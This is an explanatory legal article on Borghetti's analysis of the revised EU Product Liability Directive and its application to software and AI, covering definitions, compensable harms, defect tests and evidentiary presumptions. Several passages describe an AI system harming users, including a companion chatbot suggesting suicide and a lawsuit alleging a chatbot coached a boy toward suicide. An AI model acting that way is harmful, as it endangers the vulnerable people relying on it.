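# Jean-Sébastien Borghetti on the Revised EU Product Liability Directive and Software

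## Borghetti and the two Product Liability Directives

Product liability law determines who pays when a product injures someone or damages their property. In the European Union, it has been based since 1985 on a single directive, a law that member states must write into their own national rules. The directive's replacement, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that come onto the market from 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product.

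Jean-Sébastien Borghetti, a French professor of private law, helped draft a model for the replacement directive and then criticised the version the European Commission proposed in September 2022. He found the proposal technically convincing but thought it extended an instrument that compensates few of the people injured by defective products.

He has held his chair at the université Paris-Panthéon-Assas since 2009, but he was working on product liability before then. He wrote his doctoral thesis on it at the Sorbonne and in 2004 published a 756-page comparative study, *La Responsabilité du fait des produits*. He also began writing about AI some years before the Commission proposed anything. The university's *Liste des publications de Jean-Sébastien Borghetti* (2023) includes a 2017 conference paper on accidents caused by autonomous AI and two pieces from 2019, one on how AI can be defective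 and one on what the basis of civil liability for AI should be.

### The 1985 Directive

Under the 1985 Directive (Council Directive 85/374/EEC), an injured person must prove damage, a defect in the product, and a causal link between the two, but not fault. Lawyers call this strict liability. If a kettle explodes and burns its owner, the owner must show that the kettle was less safe than it should have been and that this caused the burn, but does not have to show that anyone at the factory was careless.

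*Taking EU Product Liability Law Seriously* (Borghetti, 2023) summarises the remaining rules. A product is any movable thing, or electricity. It is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, taking all the circumstances into account. Liability falls on the manufacturer of the finished product, of a component or of a raw material, on anyone who sells the product under their own name, and on whoever imports it into the EU. A supplier is liable only if nobody can identify the producer or importer and the supplier fails to name them, or its own source, within a reasonable time. Compensation covers bodily injury and, above a threshold of €500, damage to property for private use. The producer can raise several defences, the most disputed being that nobody could have known of the risk when the product went into circulation. A claimant has three years to sue from the day they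 knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the producer's identity. In any case, the claim expires ten years after the producer put that particular item into circulation.

In the 1960s, thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, convinced many European lawyers that fault was too hard to prove. American courts had already moved to strict liability. The first draft of the European Directive dates from 1976, but several governments feared the cost to industry, and agreement came only in 1985. The compromise kept the defence for unknowable risks but let each state opt out of it. Borghetti finds it ironic that the Directive defines a defect by an American test based on what consumers expect, since by 1985 American lawyers were largely abandoning that test for faults of design and instruction. This matters for software because copies of a program are identical, so their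 defects are generally faults of design or instruction.

The exact wording of the EU text also matters because national parliaments have little freedom to depart from it. In 2002 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that member states may give claimants neither less protection than the Directive provides nor more, and that France and Greece had broken EU law by giving them more. The EU kept that principle in 2024, so a national parliament that finds the new rules too weak cannot add to them unless the Directive itself allows it.

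### Why software fitted it badly

The word "movable" in the 1985 Directive covers physical goods such as kettles, but it was debatable whether it also covered software that is downloaded or runs on a remote server. The 1985 rules also excluded services, and much software is now supplied as a service. In the recitals to the revised Directive, the EU legislature acknowledged that the meaning of "product" had caused inconsistency and legal uncertainty, and that injured people had trouble gathering evidence as products grew more complex.

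The old rules also fit software poorly because they treat a product as finished when it leaves the producer, which is why the ten-year liability period starts then. A software producer can keep changing the program for years after the sale, and an update can make a safe phone unsafe. Borghetti includes the time at which a defect is judged among the points that digitalisation unsettles, along with the definition of a product and the types of damage that deserve compensation.

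The European Law Institute (ELI), an independent body of European lawyers that drafts model laws, reached a similar conclusion. Its *ELI Draft of a Revised Product Liability Directive* (2022) says the 1985 text survived many changes because it favoured no technology or industry, but argues that the gradual merging of physical and digital goods made it inadequate.

### From the expert group to the adopted text

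The Commission first planned only to produce guidelines to help courts apply the 1985 Directive to new products, including AI. In 2018 it set up an Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, on which Borghetti sat until 2020. The group produced a report in 2019, but the guidelines were never published. Borghetti doubts that they could have done enough, because they might have brought software within the word "product" but could not have adapted the other rules to it or widened the range of people whom a victim can sue.

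Meanwhile the Commission had decided to revise the Directive itself and opened a public consultation in autumn 2021. Seven professors, including Bernhard Koch and Borghetti, answered it for the ELI in *Response of the European Law Institute to the Public Consultation*. Another of the seven, Christiane Wendehorst of the University of Vienna, had also drafted a tentative but complete new directive, too late for the group to work it into the response. The group returned to her draft in spring 2022, with Koch and Borghetti leading the work as reporters and Wendehorst as chair. The ELI's council approved the result on 5 July 2022.

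The European Law Institute (ELI) offered this draft as a toolbox and called it very tentative. Because it is a collective text, no single clause is reliable evidence of Borghetti's own views. The Commission published its own proposal twelve weeks later, on 28 September. Some of the ELI's ideas did not become law. For example, the adopted Directive has no equivalent of the ELI draft's chapter on liability for breaching product safety duties.

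In May 2023, Borghetti expected a new directive by spring 2024. It came about half a year later than he expected. Parliament voted on 12 March 2024 and then had to correct its text in September, as a note from the Council of the EU (2024) explains. The Council, which represents the national governments, adopted the Directive on 10 October, according to Mondaq's *Nouvelle Directive Produits*. The act is dated 23 October and entered into force on 8 December 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose it into national law, according to the European Parliament's *Responsabilité du fait des produits défectueux* (2024).

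As first printed, the new rules covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and the old rules covered those placed on it before 9 December, so neither applied to a product launched on the day itself. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed the gap in May by changing "after 9 December" to "after 8 December". The 1985 rules still govern products placed on the market earlier, and with a ten-year expiry period, courts will be applying them well into the 2030s.

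The Commission had paired its 2022 proposal with a proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to bring fault-based claims over AI under national law. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive and formally did so on 6 October 2025 (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*, 2026). In *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD*, the law firm Bird & Bird sees the withdrawal as a shift from civil liability to risk-based compliance and names two instruments that remain: the AI Act, which regulates how companies build and supply AI systems, and the revised Directive. Of the two, only the revised Directive, which Borghetti criticised, gives an injured person a claim for compensation. Claimants can still rely on national rules on fault and contract, but without the help that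 the withdrawn text would have given them.

### How far France has got

France has been slow to transpose the Directive. In December 2025 a member of the National Assembly asked the justice minister when Parliament would receive a transposition bill, and whether it would be a separate bill or part of the general reform of civil liability, pending since 2017 (Houlié, *Délais de transposition de la directive européenne 2024/2853*). Rossi and Morales (2026), in *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*, found no legislative step in France or Spain by the end of that month, whereas the German government had already approved a bill that follows the Directive almost word for word.

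On 27 January 2026 the French justice ministry sent the Paris Bar a draft that amends articles 1245 to 1245-17 of the Civil Code, which contain the 1985 rules in French law. Kowalski (2026) reviewed it for the Bar's council in *Rapport sur le projet de transposition en droit français de la directive*. He thought it broadly faithful but found that it did not expressly mention medically recognised psychological harm, left out the destruction or corruption of private data, and did not deal with the liability of a company whose defective software component ends up in someone else's product. The last two are central to the reform's aims for digital products. The ministry chose not to add interconnection and cybersecurity to the list of factors for judging a defect because it considered the existing list general enough, and Kowalski accepted that.

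It is less clear what has happened to the draft since. Vie publique's *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d’adaptation au droit de l’Union européenne* is the official file on a new government bill of 25 November 2026, which adapts French law to EU rules in fields from finance to consumer protection. On 3 December actuEL DJ's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l’avenir incertain* reported that the bill had 52 articles and that the previous bill of the same type had still not passed. Its summary names foreign investment, the AI Act, environmental crime and compliance, but not product liability. If either bill does carry the transposition, France will almost certainly miss the deadline of 9 December. A directive does not by itself bind private companies, so until France legislates, a person who sues a manufacturer there must rely on the existing Civil Code articles, which judges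 have to read in line with the new Directive as far as the wording allows.

### Which texts are his own

Borghetti has written about this reform both alone and as part of the ELI's teams, and his solo work is better evidence of his own views. It includes a chapter on the Commission proposal, "Adapting Product Liability to Digitalization: Trying Not to Put New Wine Into Old Wineskins", in a 2023 volume on AI liability, and the article of the same year. Borghetti (2025), in *Responsabilité civile et intelligence artificielle*, gives a French view of civil liability and AI, and is the only solo piece here that postdates the Directive's adoption.

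The European Law Institute (ELI) sent the Commission its feedback on the proposal in 2023. In 2026 it published *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime*, a supplement to the 2022 draft. According to the institute's follow-up page, *ELI Webinar on Product Liability and Digital Harms* (2026), the supplement examines whether providers of social media and AI chatbots may be liable under the new rules, and Christian Twigg-Flesner, Wendehorst and Pascal Pichonnaz presented it. All three belonged to the 2022 team. Borghetti was not among the speakers, and the paper is best read as the institute's position rather than his.

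| Text | Date | Who wrote it | Before or after adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to the Commission's consultation | January 2022 | Koch and colleagues, seven authors including Borghetti | Before |
| ELI draft directive | July 2022 | European Law Institute, with Borghetti and Koch as reporters | Before |
| "Adapting Product Liability to Digitalization" | 2023 | Borghetti alone | Before |
| ELI feedback on the proposal | 2023 | European Law Institute | Before |
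| *Taking EU Product Liability Law Seriously* | Written May 2023, published December 2023 | Borghetti alone | Before |
| *Responsabilité civile et intelligence artificielle* | 2025 | Borghetti alone | After |
| *Liability for Defective Software* | June 2026 | European Law Institute | After |

Most of his criticism therefore concerns a draft, and each objection needs checking against the wording that became law.

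In the 2023 article, Borghetti also sets the standard by which he judges the reform. He complains that lawyers argued over its technical details and hardly ever asked what product liability law is for. Its two official purposes are a common market and the protection of consumers. He finds the market argument weak. EU rules on cross-border disputes normally apply the law of the country where the victim lives or where the product was on sale, so a German and an Italian manufacturer selling in France already face the same French law. He adds that liability is a remote and fairly small cost, which the managers who decide to launch a product seldom bear. His first point rules out discrimination between producers, but they would still have to deal with a different law in each country where they sell.

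The European Union kept both purposes in Article 1 of the new Directive. The article now refers to "consumers and other natural persons", which addresses Borghetti's smaller complaint that talk of consumers obscures workers injured by defective machines. But if the market argument is as weak as he believes, the law has to be justified by what it does for injured people. His proposals follow from that. He would make suppliers and online platforms liable as a matter of principle, and would reconsider both the defence for unknowable risks and the ten-year limit where someone has suffered bodily injury.

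## Which software and which harms the Directive covers

The revised Directive applies to nearly all software that a business supplies, but it compensates only a few kinds of harm. For a person hurt by an AI system, both the software and the harm must be covered before a court considers whether the system was defective.

### Software, related services and information

Article 4 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines a product as any movable and adds that the term includes electricity, raw materials, digital manufacturing files and software. It does not define software, but Recital 13 lists examples such as operating systems, applications and AI systems. Under the same recital, a program is a product whether it is stored on the user's phone, run in the cloud or supplied as software as a service, which runs on the provider's servers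 and reaches the customer over a network. The developer counts as the manufacturer, and so does the provider of an AI system under the AI Act.

The European Law Institute's 2022 draft used a different term, "digital product", and took its meaning from a 2019 directive on consumer contracts for digital content and digital services. The Court of Justice's rulings on those contracts would then also have determined what the same words meant in product liability law.

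The Commission preferred the term "software". The European Law Institute questioned that choice in its feedback, *European Commission's Proposal for a Revised Product Liability Directive* (2023), for which Borghetti was again a reporter. The institute could not tell whether the proposal covered digital content that performs no task of its own. It also wanted an express statement that software as a service is a product, because a victim has no reason to care whether someone bought the program outright or pays a subscription. The legislature included that statement only in a recital, which guides interpretation but does not bind by itself.

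The Directive mostly does not cover digital content. Under recital 13, information is not a product, so the Directive does not apply to the content of e-books and media files or to mere source code. It does cover digital manufacturing files, because they control a machine. If a faulty design file produces a dangerous 3D-printed part, the file's developer can be liable.

The Directive also does not cover services as such, except for related services. A related service is a digital service without which a product could not perform one of its functions, such as live traffic data in a navigation system or the service that regulates a smart fridge's temperature. The Directive treats it as a component of the product if it is within the manufacturer's control, meaning that the manufacturer supplies it or consents to someone else supplying it. Recommending a brand or merely making a connection technically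 possible does not count as consent. Internet access is never a related service, although a product that becomes dangerous when the connection drops may itself be defective. The 2022 draft made a similar distinction, under which a phone's operating system is an element of the phone, while a banking app that the owner installs later is a separate product.

The Directive exempts free and open-source software that is developed and supplied outside any commercial activity, so volunteers who publish code in an open repository are not liable under it. The exemption does not apply if the supplier charges for the software, or takes personal data in return and uses them for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. If a thermostat maker builds a volunteer's free code into its thermostat, the maker, not the volunteer, is liable for defects in the code.

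### Borghetti's warning about uncertainty

In 2023 Borghetti predicted that the new definitions would at first make matters worse for claimants. Product liability exists as a separate regime because the law distinguishes products from services, and he noted that the distinction had never been entirely clear. Adding software and related services blurs it further and makes it harder to explain why the law should treat manufacturers more strictly than service providers.

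Courts take a long time to settle such questions. Nearly forty years after the 1985 Directive, national judges were still regularly sending them to the Court of Justice, which had directly addressed the meaning of defect in only one judgment. Meanwhile, people with good claims may decide not to sue because they cannot tell whether the law is on their side. Borghetti thought this uncertainty protects defendants, especially where one side is much stronger than the other, as is common in product liability. He accepted it as a drawback of reform, provided that the reform dealt with the right problems.

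The adopted text partly supports Borghetti. Recital 13 covers software supplied as a service, recital 17 excludes services as such, and neither gives a test for distinguishing them. But it was unclear whether the 1985 Directive covered even downloaded software, so a person injured by an app now has a firmer basis for a claim, and the uncertainty now concerns online services.

### Who is using the software?

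The European Law Institute proposed a test in its June 2026 paper. Borghetti is one of the paper's four "further authors", listed after Koch, Wendehorst and Piotr Machnikowski.

The paper responds to litigation in the United States, where claimants have filed thousands of lawsuits against social media and chatbot companies. A Los Angeles jury has found Meta and YouTube liable over the design of their platforms and their failure to warn. In another case, the parents of a boy who killed himself allege that ChatGPT coached him into it. The institute expects similar claims in Europe.

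Its test starts from the reason for making manufacturers answer for defects. They normally part with a product before anyone uses it, so they have the chance to make it safe first. The institute concedes that this is less obvious for software, which the provider may keep running and changing on its own servers. It therefore looks at who uses the software under their own authority. A person who buys a car uses the car, whereas a person who takes a taxi receives a service from a company that uses the car. Four criteria help to decide:

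1. Who chooses this software for the task over some other means?
2. Who decides when, how often and in what circumstances it runs?
3. Who enters the prompts, commands or other data?
4. Who mainly oversees and checks the output?

The provider has supplied a product if the answers point to the customer, and a service if they point to the provider itself. The same system can be both, depending on the defendant. Suppose a hospital's cancer-detection system wrongly clears a patient. The system is a product in a claim against the developer, but its use is part of a service in a claim against the hospital. If the patient had uploaded a photograph to a skin-cancer app herself, she would have been the user.

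The institute applies the test to a companion chatbot that strongly suggests suicide as a solution to a lonely person who turned to it for company and advice. The person attempts suicide and survives with severe injuries. The user chose the chatbot, decided when to open it and typed the prompts. The fourth criterion fits less well because someone relying on a chatbot in a crisis is hardly supervising it, though no employee is checking the output either. The institute concludes that the chatbot is clearly a product but leaves national courts to decide whether it is defective.

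A social media feed is harder to classify. Users open the app when they like, but the platform chooses the system that selects and orders the posts. The institute thinks such a system may be part of a service, but does not explain how to weigh the criteria when they conflict.

### Three routes for chatbots and social media

A claimant's most direct route is to show that the online offering is itself software, as with the companion chatbot. The provider is then liable as its manufacturer if the software is defective and causes a harm the Directive lists. If the offering is a service, the European Law Institute suggests two other routes.

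One of them extends *Veedfald*, a 2001 Court of Justice judgment. A hospital had prepared a defective fluid to preserve a donated kidney, and the kidney was lost before another hospital under the same authority could transplant it. The Court held that the authority had put the fluid into circulation, even though the fluid had never been for sale and the authority was providing medical treatment. In line with that ruling, the revised Directive now defines "putting into service" to cover the first commercial use of a product that nobody has marketed, and "manufacturer" to include someone who makes a product for their own use.

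By analogy, a social media company that wrote its own content moderation system, or had it written, could be liable as the system's manufacturer even if the platform is a service. A company that uses somebody else's system would not be liable as its manufacturer, so an injured user would have to sue the developer or rely on national law. In 2011 the Court held that the 1985 Directive did not govern a hospital's liability for a heated mattress made by another firm, although national law could still make the hospital liable.

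The remaining argument for coverage starts from the app on the user's phone, which is undoubtedly a product. The service behind the app might be a related service, since the app could not perform its function without it, and a defect in the service could then make the app defective. The institute asks whether this argument is too far-fetched, and there is reason to think it is. It could bring a great many online services under the Directive merely because customers reach them through an app, even though recital 17 excludes services as such.

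Only the Court of Justice can settle whether the four criteria are right, whether *Veedfald* extends to software so closely tied to a service, and whether a service can be a component of the app that gives access to it. Since older products stay under the 1985 rules, a ruling is probably years away. Recital 58 describes substantially modified products as essentially new, which suggests that a major new version of an existing chatbot would come under the revised Directive and a minor update would not. A claimant may therefore have to prove which version harmed her.

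### One wrong recipe, three results

A chatbot or a feed delivers words and pictures, so its provider may argue that it only passed on information. In *Krone* (2021), the Court of Justice refused to apply product liability where a newspaper had merely communicated harmful advice. The European Law Institute uses three versions of one accident to test how far that protection goes. A social media user with a skin disease finds a recipe for a horseradish poultice, leaves the poultice on for eight hours instead of the correct eight minutes, and suffers serious skin irritation.

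In one version, another user mistyped the time and the platform displayed the post unchanged. The institute would protect the platform, as the court protected the newspaper in *Krone*. In another, the platform's AI system wrote the recipe itself from several sources. The platform is liable as the manufacturer of a defective system, because the error came from the system's operation. In the last version, several users had posted the recipe correctly, but the system showed only the wrong one because faulty training made it favour the longest treatment times. The institute again attributes the injury to the system, although here the claim depends on extending *Veedfald* to the platform's own software.

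The institute adds that its approach is consistent with the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online intermediaries. That law's exemptions can protect a platform that hosts other people's content, but the institute reads them as not covering the platform's own functions.

The case of the generated recipe is the easiest to accept, since no other user wrote the dangerous instruction. The difference between displaying and selecting is much smaller, because an AI system picked the mistyped post even when the platform merely displayed it. The selection case differs because correct recipes were available and training had led the system to favor the wrong one, but the user cannot see this from her screen. She may need to know how the platform trained its system before she can tell whether the Directive covers her claim, and Borghetti expected this kind of doubt to deter people from suing.

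### Which harms count

Article 6 contains a closed list of harms. The institute's 2022 draft was more generous on several of them.

| Harm | ELI draft (2022) | Revised Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Death and physical injury | Yes | Yes |
| Psychological harm | If it is, or is likely to become, a recognised illness | If medically recognised |
| Private or mixed-use property | Yes, except the defective product itself | Yes, except the defective product itself and a product damaged by its own built-in component |
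| Purely professional property | Yes | No |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Yes | Only data not used for professional purposes |
| Leaked data | Yes | No |
| Pure economic loss | No | No |

Recital 21 limits psychological harm to medically certified conditions that affect the person's general health and could need treatment. A chatbot user's clinical depression may qualify, but mere anxiety or distress does not. The European Law Institute warns that this may be narrower than some national laws. When a listed harm occurs, the Directive covers all resulting financial losses, as well as pain and suffering where national law compensates them.

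Under the exception for built-in components, if faulty driving software installed by the carmaker wrecks a car, the owner can claim for her injuries and her damaged garage but not for the car. The institute objected to this rule in its 2023 feedback, giving the example of a driver who could claim for a car damaged by replacement tyres but not for one damaged by its original tyres.

The rule for data is stricter than the rule for property. A photographer who uses one laptop for work and for family pictures can claim for the laptop if a defective program destroys it. She can also claim for the family pictures, but not for her clients' files or for any file she uses for both purposes. The Commission had proposed to cover mixed-use data, but the legislature excluded such data for fear of too many lawsuits. The Directive does not cover data leaks because EU data protection law deals with them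 separately. The institute had pointed out a gap in that law, which gives no claim where the data were simply stored on the victim's own device and no company was processing them.

The Directive therefore does not cover many typical AI harms. Recital 24 gives discrimination, privacy infringements and pure economic loss, which is money lost without any injury or damage to property or data, as examples. A credit-scoring system that discriminates against an applicant is software and may well be defective, but being refused a loan is not a harm the Directive covers. The same is true of losing savings through investment software. The European Law Institute adds manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people, which are covered only if they lead to a harm the Directive recognises, such as a recognised illness.

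### Professional property

Borghetti would add professional property to the list, which he considers the most important issue in property damage. His example is the 1999 fire in the Mont Blanc tunnel between France and Italy, which destroyed professional property worth tens if not hundreds of millions of euros. If a defective engine caused the fire, as some have suspected, the 1985 Directive would have governed only part of the producer's liability, and the rest might have depended on whether French or Italian law applied. He argues that a directive meant to harmonise the law cannot leave out losses of this size. He would cover all property, whether owned by a person or a company, except the defective product itself.

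Borghetti expects the extra burden on producers to be limited, since they are already liable for fault and liability for defects is often close to fault liability. They could insure against the added liability, and he would let them limit or exclude liability for this kind of damage by contract. France already has the wider rule and allows such contract terms.

The argument for leaving the matter to contract is that businesses can agree in advance who bears a loss and set the price accordingly. Borghetti concedes that this makes sense but finds it incompatible with the aim of harmonisation. Contract works for a factory that licenses software directly from the developer, but it doesn't help a haulier whose lorry burns because of a defect in somebody else's engine, since the haulier has no contract with the engine's maker. However, Borghetti doubts that a common market needs harmonised product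 liability. Anyone who agrees with him that the law should mainly compensate injured people has less reason to extend it to companies' machinery.

The EU kept the exclusion and allows only natural persons to claim. The institute had asked the EU to drop the second limit because families in some countries own buildings through a company for tax reasons, and they would get no compensation if a defective product damaged those buildings.

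### Whether standalone software should be included

A developer might accept strict liability for software that steers a car but think it disproportionate for a standalone app. Defects in traditional products are rare, whereas errors in software are constant and largely unavoidable, as the European Law Institute acknowledges. A single faulty update can reach every user at once, and the Directive does not let the developer exclude liability to injured people by contract.

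The Directive's list of harms limits which software can give rise to liability. An app that crashes, wastes time or loses its user money creates no liability unless it also injures someone or damages property or private data. Programs such as the skin-cancer app can still create liability, and they can do as much harm as a faulty medical device.

Borghetti gives the stronger answer when he describes liability for defects as a middle ground between liability for fault and liability for any harm a product causes. The law does not require perfect safety. Since software errors are generally design errors, a claimant normally has to show that the product was not designed as it should have been. This is reassuring for developers, but it also means the injured person may have to prove something very close to fault.

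## What makes software defective, and how an injured person can prove it

Article 10(1) of the revised Directive keeps the 1985 rule that the injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. With software, the defect is often the hardest of the three to prove, because there is no visibly broken part to show a judge and the developer holds most of the evidence.

### The safety people are entitled to expect

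Under Article 7(1), a product is defective if it fails either of two tests. It must provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect, a test that dates from 1985, and the safety that EU or national law requires, which is a new test.

Under Recital 30, the standard is the safety that the public at large may expect, so a user who trusts a chatbot blindly does not raise it. But Article 7(2)(h) requires courts to consider the specific needs of the group for whom the manufacturer intends the product, so a chatbot for children may have to be safer than one for adults. Because the test concerns safety rather than quality, a translation app is not defective merely because it translates badly.

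Critics have long called the 1985 test circular. Borghetti, following the legal scholar Jane Stapleton, says it replaces the question of what a defect is with the question of what safety people are entitled to expect. Ideally, the Directive would have answered the second question. He would still keep the test, because a definition that has to fit every product cannot be precise. A new formula would be no clearer, and lawyers would argue over whether it meant the same as the old one. He hoped that the Commission's longer list of factors would make the results more predictable, and most of that list is now in Article 7(2).

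That defence works better for kettles than for AI, because courts have few settled expectations about AI. The European Law Institute leaves national judges to decide whether people may expect a chatbot never to encourage suicide, or a medical app never to be wrong. The Court of Justice can interpret Article 7 but does not apply it to the facts of a case, so courts in two countries could disagree about the same chatbot.

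In *Boston Scientific* (2015), a case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, the Court accepted that a defective product is one that creates an abnormal risk of damage. It also allowed judges to treat every device of a model as defective once the model was found to have a potential defect. Recital 30 keeps that rule for products that people expect to be especially safe, such as life-sustaining medical devices. The reasoning suits software well, since every user of a given version normally has the same code.

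### Manufacturing, design and instruction defects

The Directive has a single definition of defect, but Borghetti thinks anyone applying it must distinguish three types. A manufacturing defect is a dangerous difference between an item and its intended design, such as a loose wire in one kettle. A design defect is in the design itself, so every item has it. An instruction defect is a lack of proper information or warnings, which makes a product more dangerous to use than it should be. Software can have a manufacturing defect, such as when a file is corrupted on its way to some users, but most of its dangerous errors are in the design or the instructions.

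This matters because Borghetti thinks only liability for manufacturing defects is truly strict. He calls the strictness of the regime something of a *trompe-l'œil*, or optical illusion. The owner of the kettle can prove a defect by comparing it with its design, without discussing anyone's conduct. But a person who alleges a design defect or missing instructions normally has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care. That amounts to proving fault, except that the careless person need not be the defendant.

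A claimant who can prove a design defect can therefore often prove fault too, and may then sue under national law instead. The Directive is worth using only if it offers something that national law does not. Now that the EU has withdrawn the AI Liability Directive, the rules on evidence described below are one of the main reasons to use the revised Directive.

The European Law Institute has since suggested a reading of Article 7(1) that would keep the regime further from fault-based liability. A claimant would only have to show that the software poses a risk that people can reasonably expect not to exist. They would not have to examine the code or show that the developer could have written it differently. The institute urges caution, because errors in software are so common that harm alone cannot prove a defect. It also notes a dispute over whether courts may weigh a product's risks against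 its benefits, or against the cost of making it safer.

Under the institute's reading, claimants would not have to argue about how to build a model. But they would still have to explain why people may expect the risk to be absent, and often the most natural explanation is that a competent developer would have removed it. Borghetti's point therefore still largely holds.

Borghetti's one regret about the proposed definition was that, unlike the European Law Institute's 2022 draft, it did not refer to the safety a product should provide according to its design, although comparing a product with its design is the usual way to identify a manufacturing defect. The Institute made the same criticism in its feedback and asked the EU to state that a departure from the design's safety requirements is itself a defect. Article 7(2)(a) of the adopted text lists design among the characteristics a court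 must consider, but the text has no such rule.

The omission could matter more for AI than for ordinary programs, because developers train a model rather than write its behaviour line by line, and training does not reliably produce what they intended. Suppose a company specifies that its chatbot must never recommend medicine doses for children, and the finished model recommends them anyway. The specification itself could have shown the defect under the 2022 draft, but under the adopted text it is only evidence of what people may expect.

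### Finding a comparison for AI

Borghetti warned in 2023 against underestimating the difficulty of proving a defect in AI products, and referred readers to his 2019 article *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence: What Should its Basis Be?*. The European Law Institute warns that rapid technical progress makes it hard to set the threshold for legitimate expectations, citing his other 2019 paper, *How can Artificial Intelligence be Defective?*.

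A court could compare an AI system with a competent human, but the two make different mistakes. A system that reads scans may find tumours that doctors overlook and miss others that any doctor would see. If the court looks only at the single case, a system that is safer than doctors overall is defective whenever it makes a mistake that a competent doctor would not. The victim of such a mistake may lose, however, if the court looks at the system's whole record, because the system does well on average. Article 7 does not settle which comparison is right.

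Under Article 7(3), a product is not defective for the sole reason that a better one, or an update, is already available or appears later. Without this rule, the best AI system could set the standard, and every competitor would be defective. Because the rule says "sole", a court can still consider the better product alongside other evidence.

Where legal requirements exist, they give the firmest standard under the new test in Article 7(1). The manufacturer's own claims also count, since Article 7(2)(a) covers how it presents the product. A company that advertises its app as a reliable way to check for cancer gives people reason to expect more of the app. The company cannot cancel that expectation with small print because, under recital 31, warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe.

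Article 7(2)(i) adds that when a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, its failure to do so counts towards finding it defective. The standard example is a smoke alarm that stays silent in a fire, but the rule may also cover some medical and security software.

### Learning, cyberattacks and missing updates

Article 7(2) also covers software that changes or becomes unsafe after the sale. Under point (c), courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features. If a system learns dangerous behaviour from its users, its ability to do so may itself be the defect. The manufacturer then cannot rely on Article 11(1)(c), the defence that the defect probably did not exist when the product came onto the market. The reason, given in Recital 32, is that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this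 causes.

Point (d) concerns other products that people can be expected to use with the product in question. The European Law Institute reads it as potentially including protection against corrupt data from another device. Point (f) covers safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity, so vulnerability to attack can be a defect, at least where the product does not meet them. If a hacker opens a smart lock through a known weakness, the lock's maker may be liable even though a criminal caused the damage.

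Missing updates come under Article 11(2). It removes the defence in Article 11(1)(c) where the defect is due to one of these causes and the cause is within the manufacturer's control:

- a related service;
- software, including updates and upgrades;
- a lack of updates or upgrades necessary to maintain safety;
- a substantial modification of the product.

Much therefore depends on whether the manufacturer controls the product. Recital 19 of the European Union's *Directive (UE) 2024/2853 du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2024) treats a product as under the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer keeps the ability (*capacité* in the French text) to supply updates itself or through a third party. Updates from a third party, like related services, count as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer consents to them.

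The Directive does not oblige anyone to issue updates, though other laws do, such as the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires security updates for digital products. But a company that could have repaired a dangerous fault and did not loses the defence that the product was safe when sold, whether or not it had a duty to repair it. This does not apply if the company supplied the repair and the owner failed to install it, because recital 51 treats that failure as beyond the manufacturer's control.

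Control also affects the date used to judge a product's safety. Under Article 7(2)(e), this is normally the date of sale or first use, but if the manufacturer keeps control of the product, it is the date that control ends. The provider of an online chatbot may still have full control when an accident happens. The court should then presumably judge the chatbot by what people could expect at the time of the accident rather than at its launch.

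Article 7(2)(g) requires courts to take product recalls into account when assessing defectiveness. The European Law Institute had objected that a recall is evidence of a defect, not a standard of safety, and feared that companies would hesitate to recall products voluntarily. Software companies have the same reason to hesitate before withdrawing a faulty release.

### Disclosure of evidence

Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose evidence it holds. In an AI case, that evidence might include test results, records of the system's operation and complaints from other users. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate and may take measures to protect trade secrets.

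Unlike the Commission proposal, the adopted article lets a court require a party to present evidence in an easily accessible and understandable form, if the cost and effort are proportionate. This matters for AI because a developer could otherwise answer a request with millions of lines of raw logs. The adopted article also makes disclosure mutual, so the developer can ask for the user's phone or chat history if it shows that it needs them for its defence.

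The European Law Institute welcomed disclosure but pointed out that it seemed to be available only once a claim was under way. Injured people often need the evidence earlier, to find out whom to sue and whether they have a realistic chance of winning. Article 9 preserves any national rules on disclosure before proceedings begin, but the directive creates no such right itself, so a claimant's position still depends on the country.

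### Presumptions of defect and causation

Article 10 contains five presumptions. In each case the defendant can still rebut what the court has presumed.

| Article | What must be established | What the court presumes |
|---|---|---|
| 10(2)(a) | The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | Defect |
| 10(2)(b) | The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage suffered | Defect |
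| 10(2)(c) | An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances | Defect |
| 10(3) | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| 10(4) | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect, a causal link or both are likely | Defect, causal link or both |

The rule on safety requirements also covers products that lack a legally required means of logging their operation. The 2022 ELI draft would have shifted the burden of proof to the company in such cases. The Commission and the legislature put a similar idea in a recital, which treats the lack of logging as a breach that triggers the presumption.

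The rule on obvious malfunctions works well for a bottle that explodes in someone's hand or a robot mower that drives into a wall. It is less useful when the product gives advice or a prediction, because a wrong answer can look exactly like a right one. As the European Law Institute observes, the claimant needs some idea of what the product should never do.

Article 10(4) is the most important presumption for AI, and the EU improved it after the Commission proposal. The European Law Institute had criticised the draft for requiring only that a defect be likely while also demanding proof "on the basis of sufficiently relevant evidence", which in most countries means more than a mere probability. By the institute's reasoning, a 51% probability would be enough if likelihood were the only requirement. The final text drops the phrase about evidence.

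The institute also asked what "excessive difficulties" meant, and for whom. Article 10(4) still does not define them, but recital 48 gives some guidance. It lists machine learning as a sign of technical complexity and states that a claimant need not explain an AI system's specific characteristics or how they make causation harder to prove. She must argue that proof is excessively difficult, but she does not have to prove the difficulty.

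### The skin-cancer app

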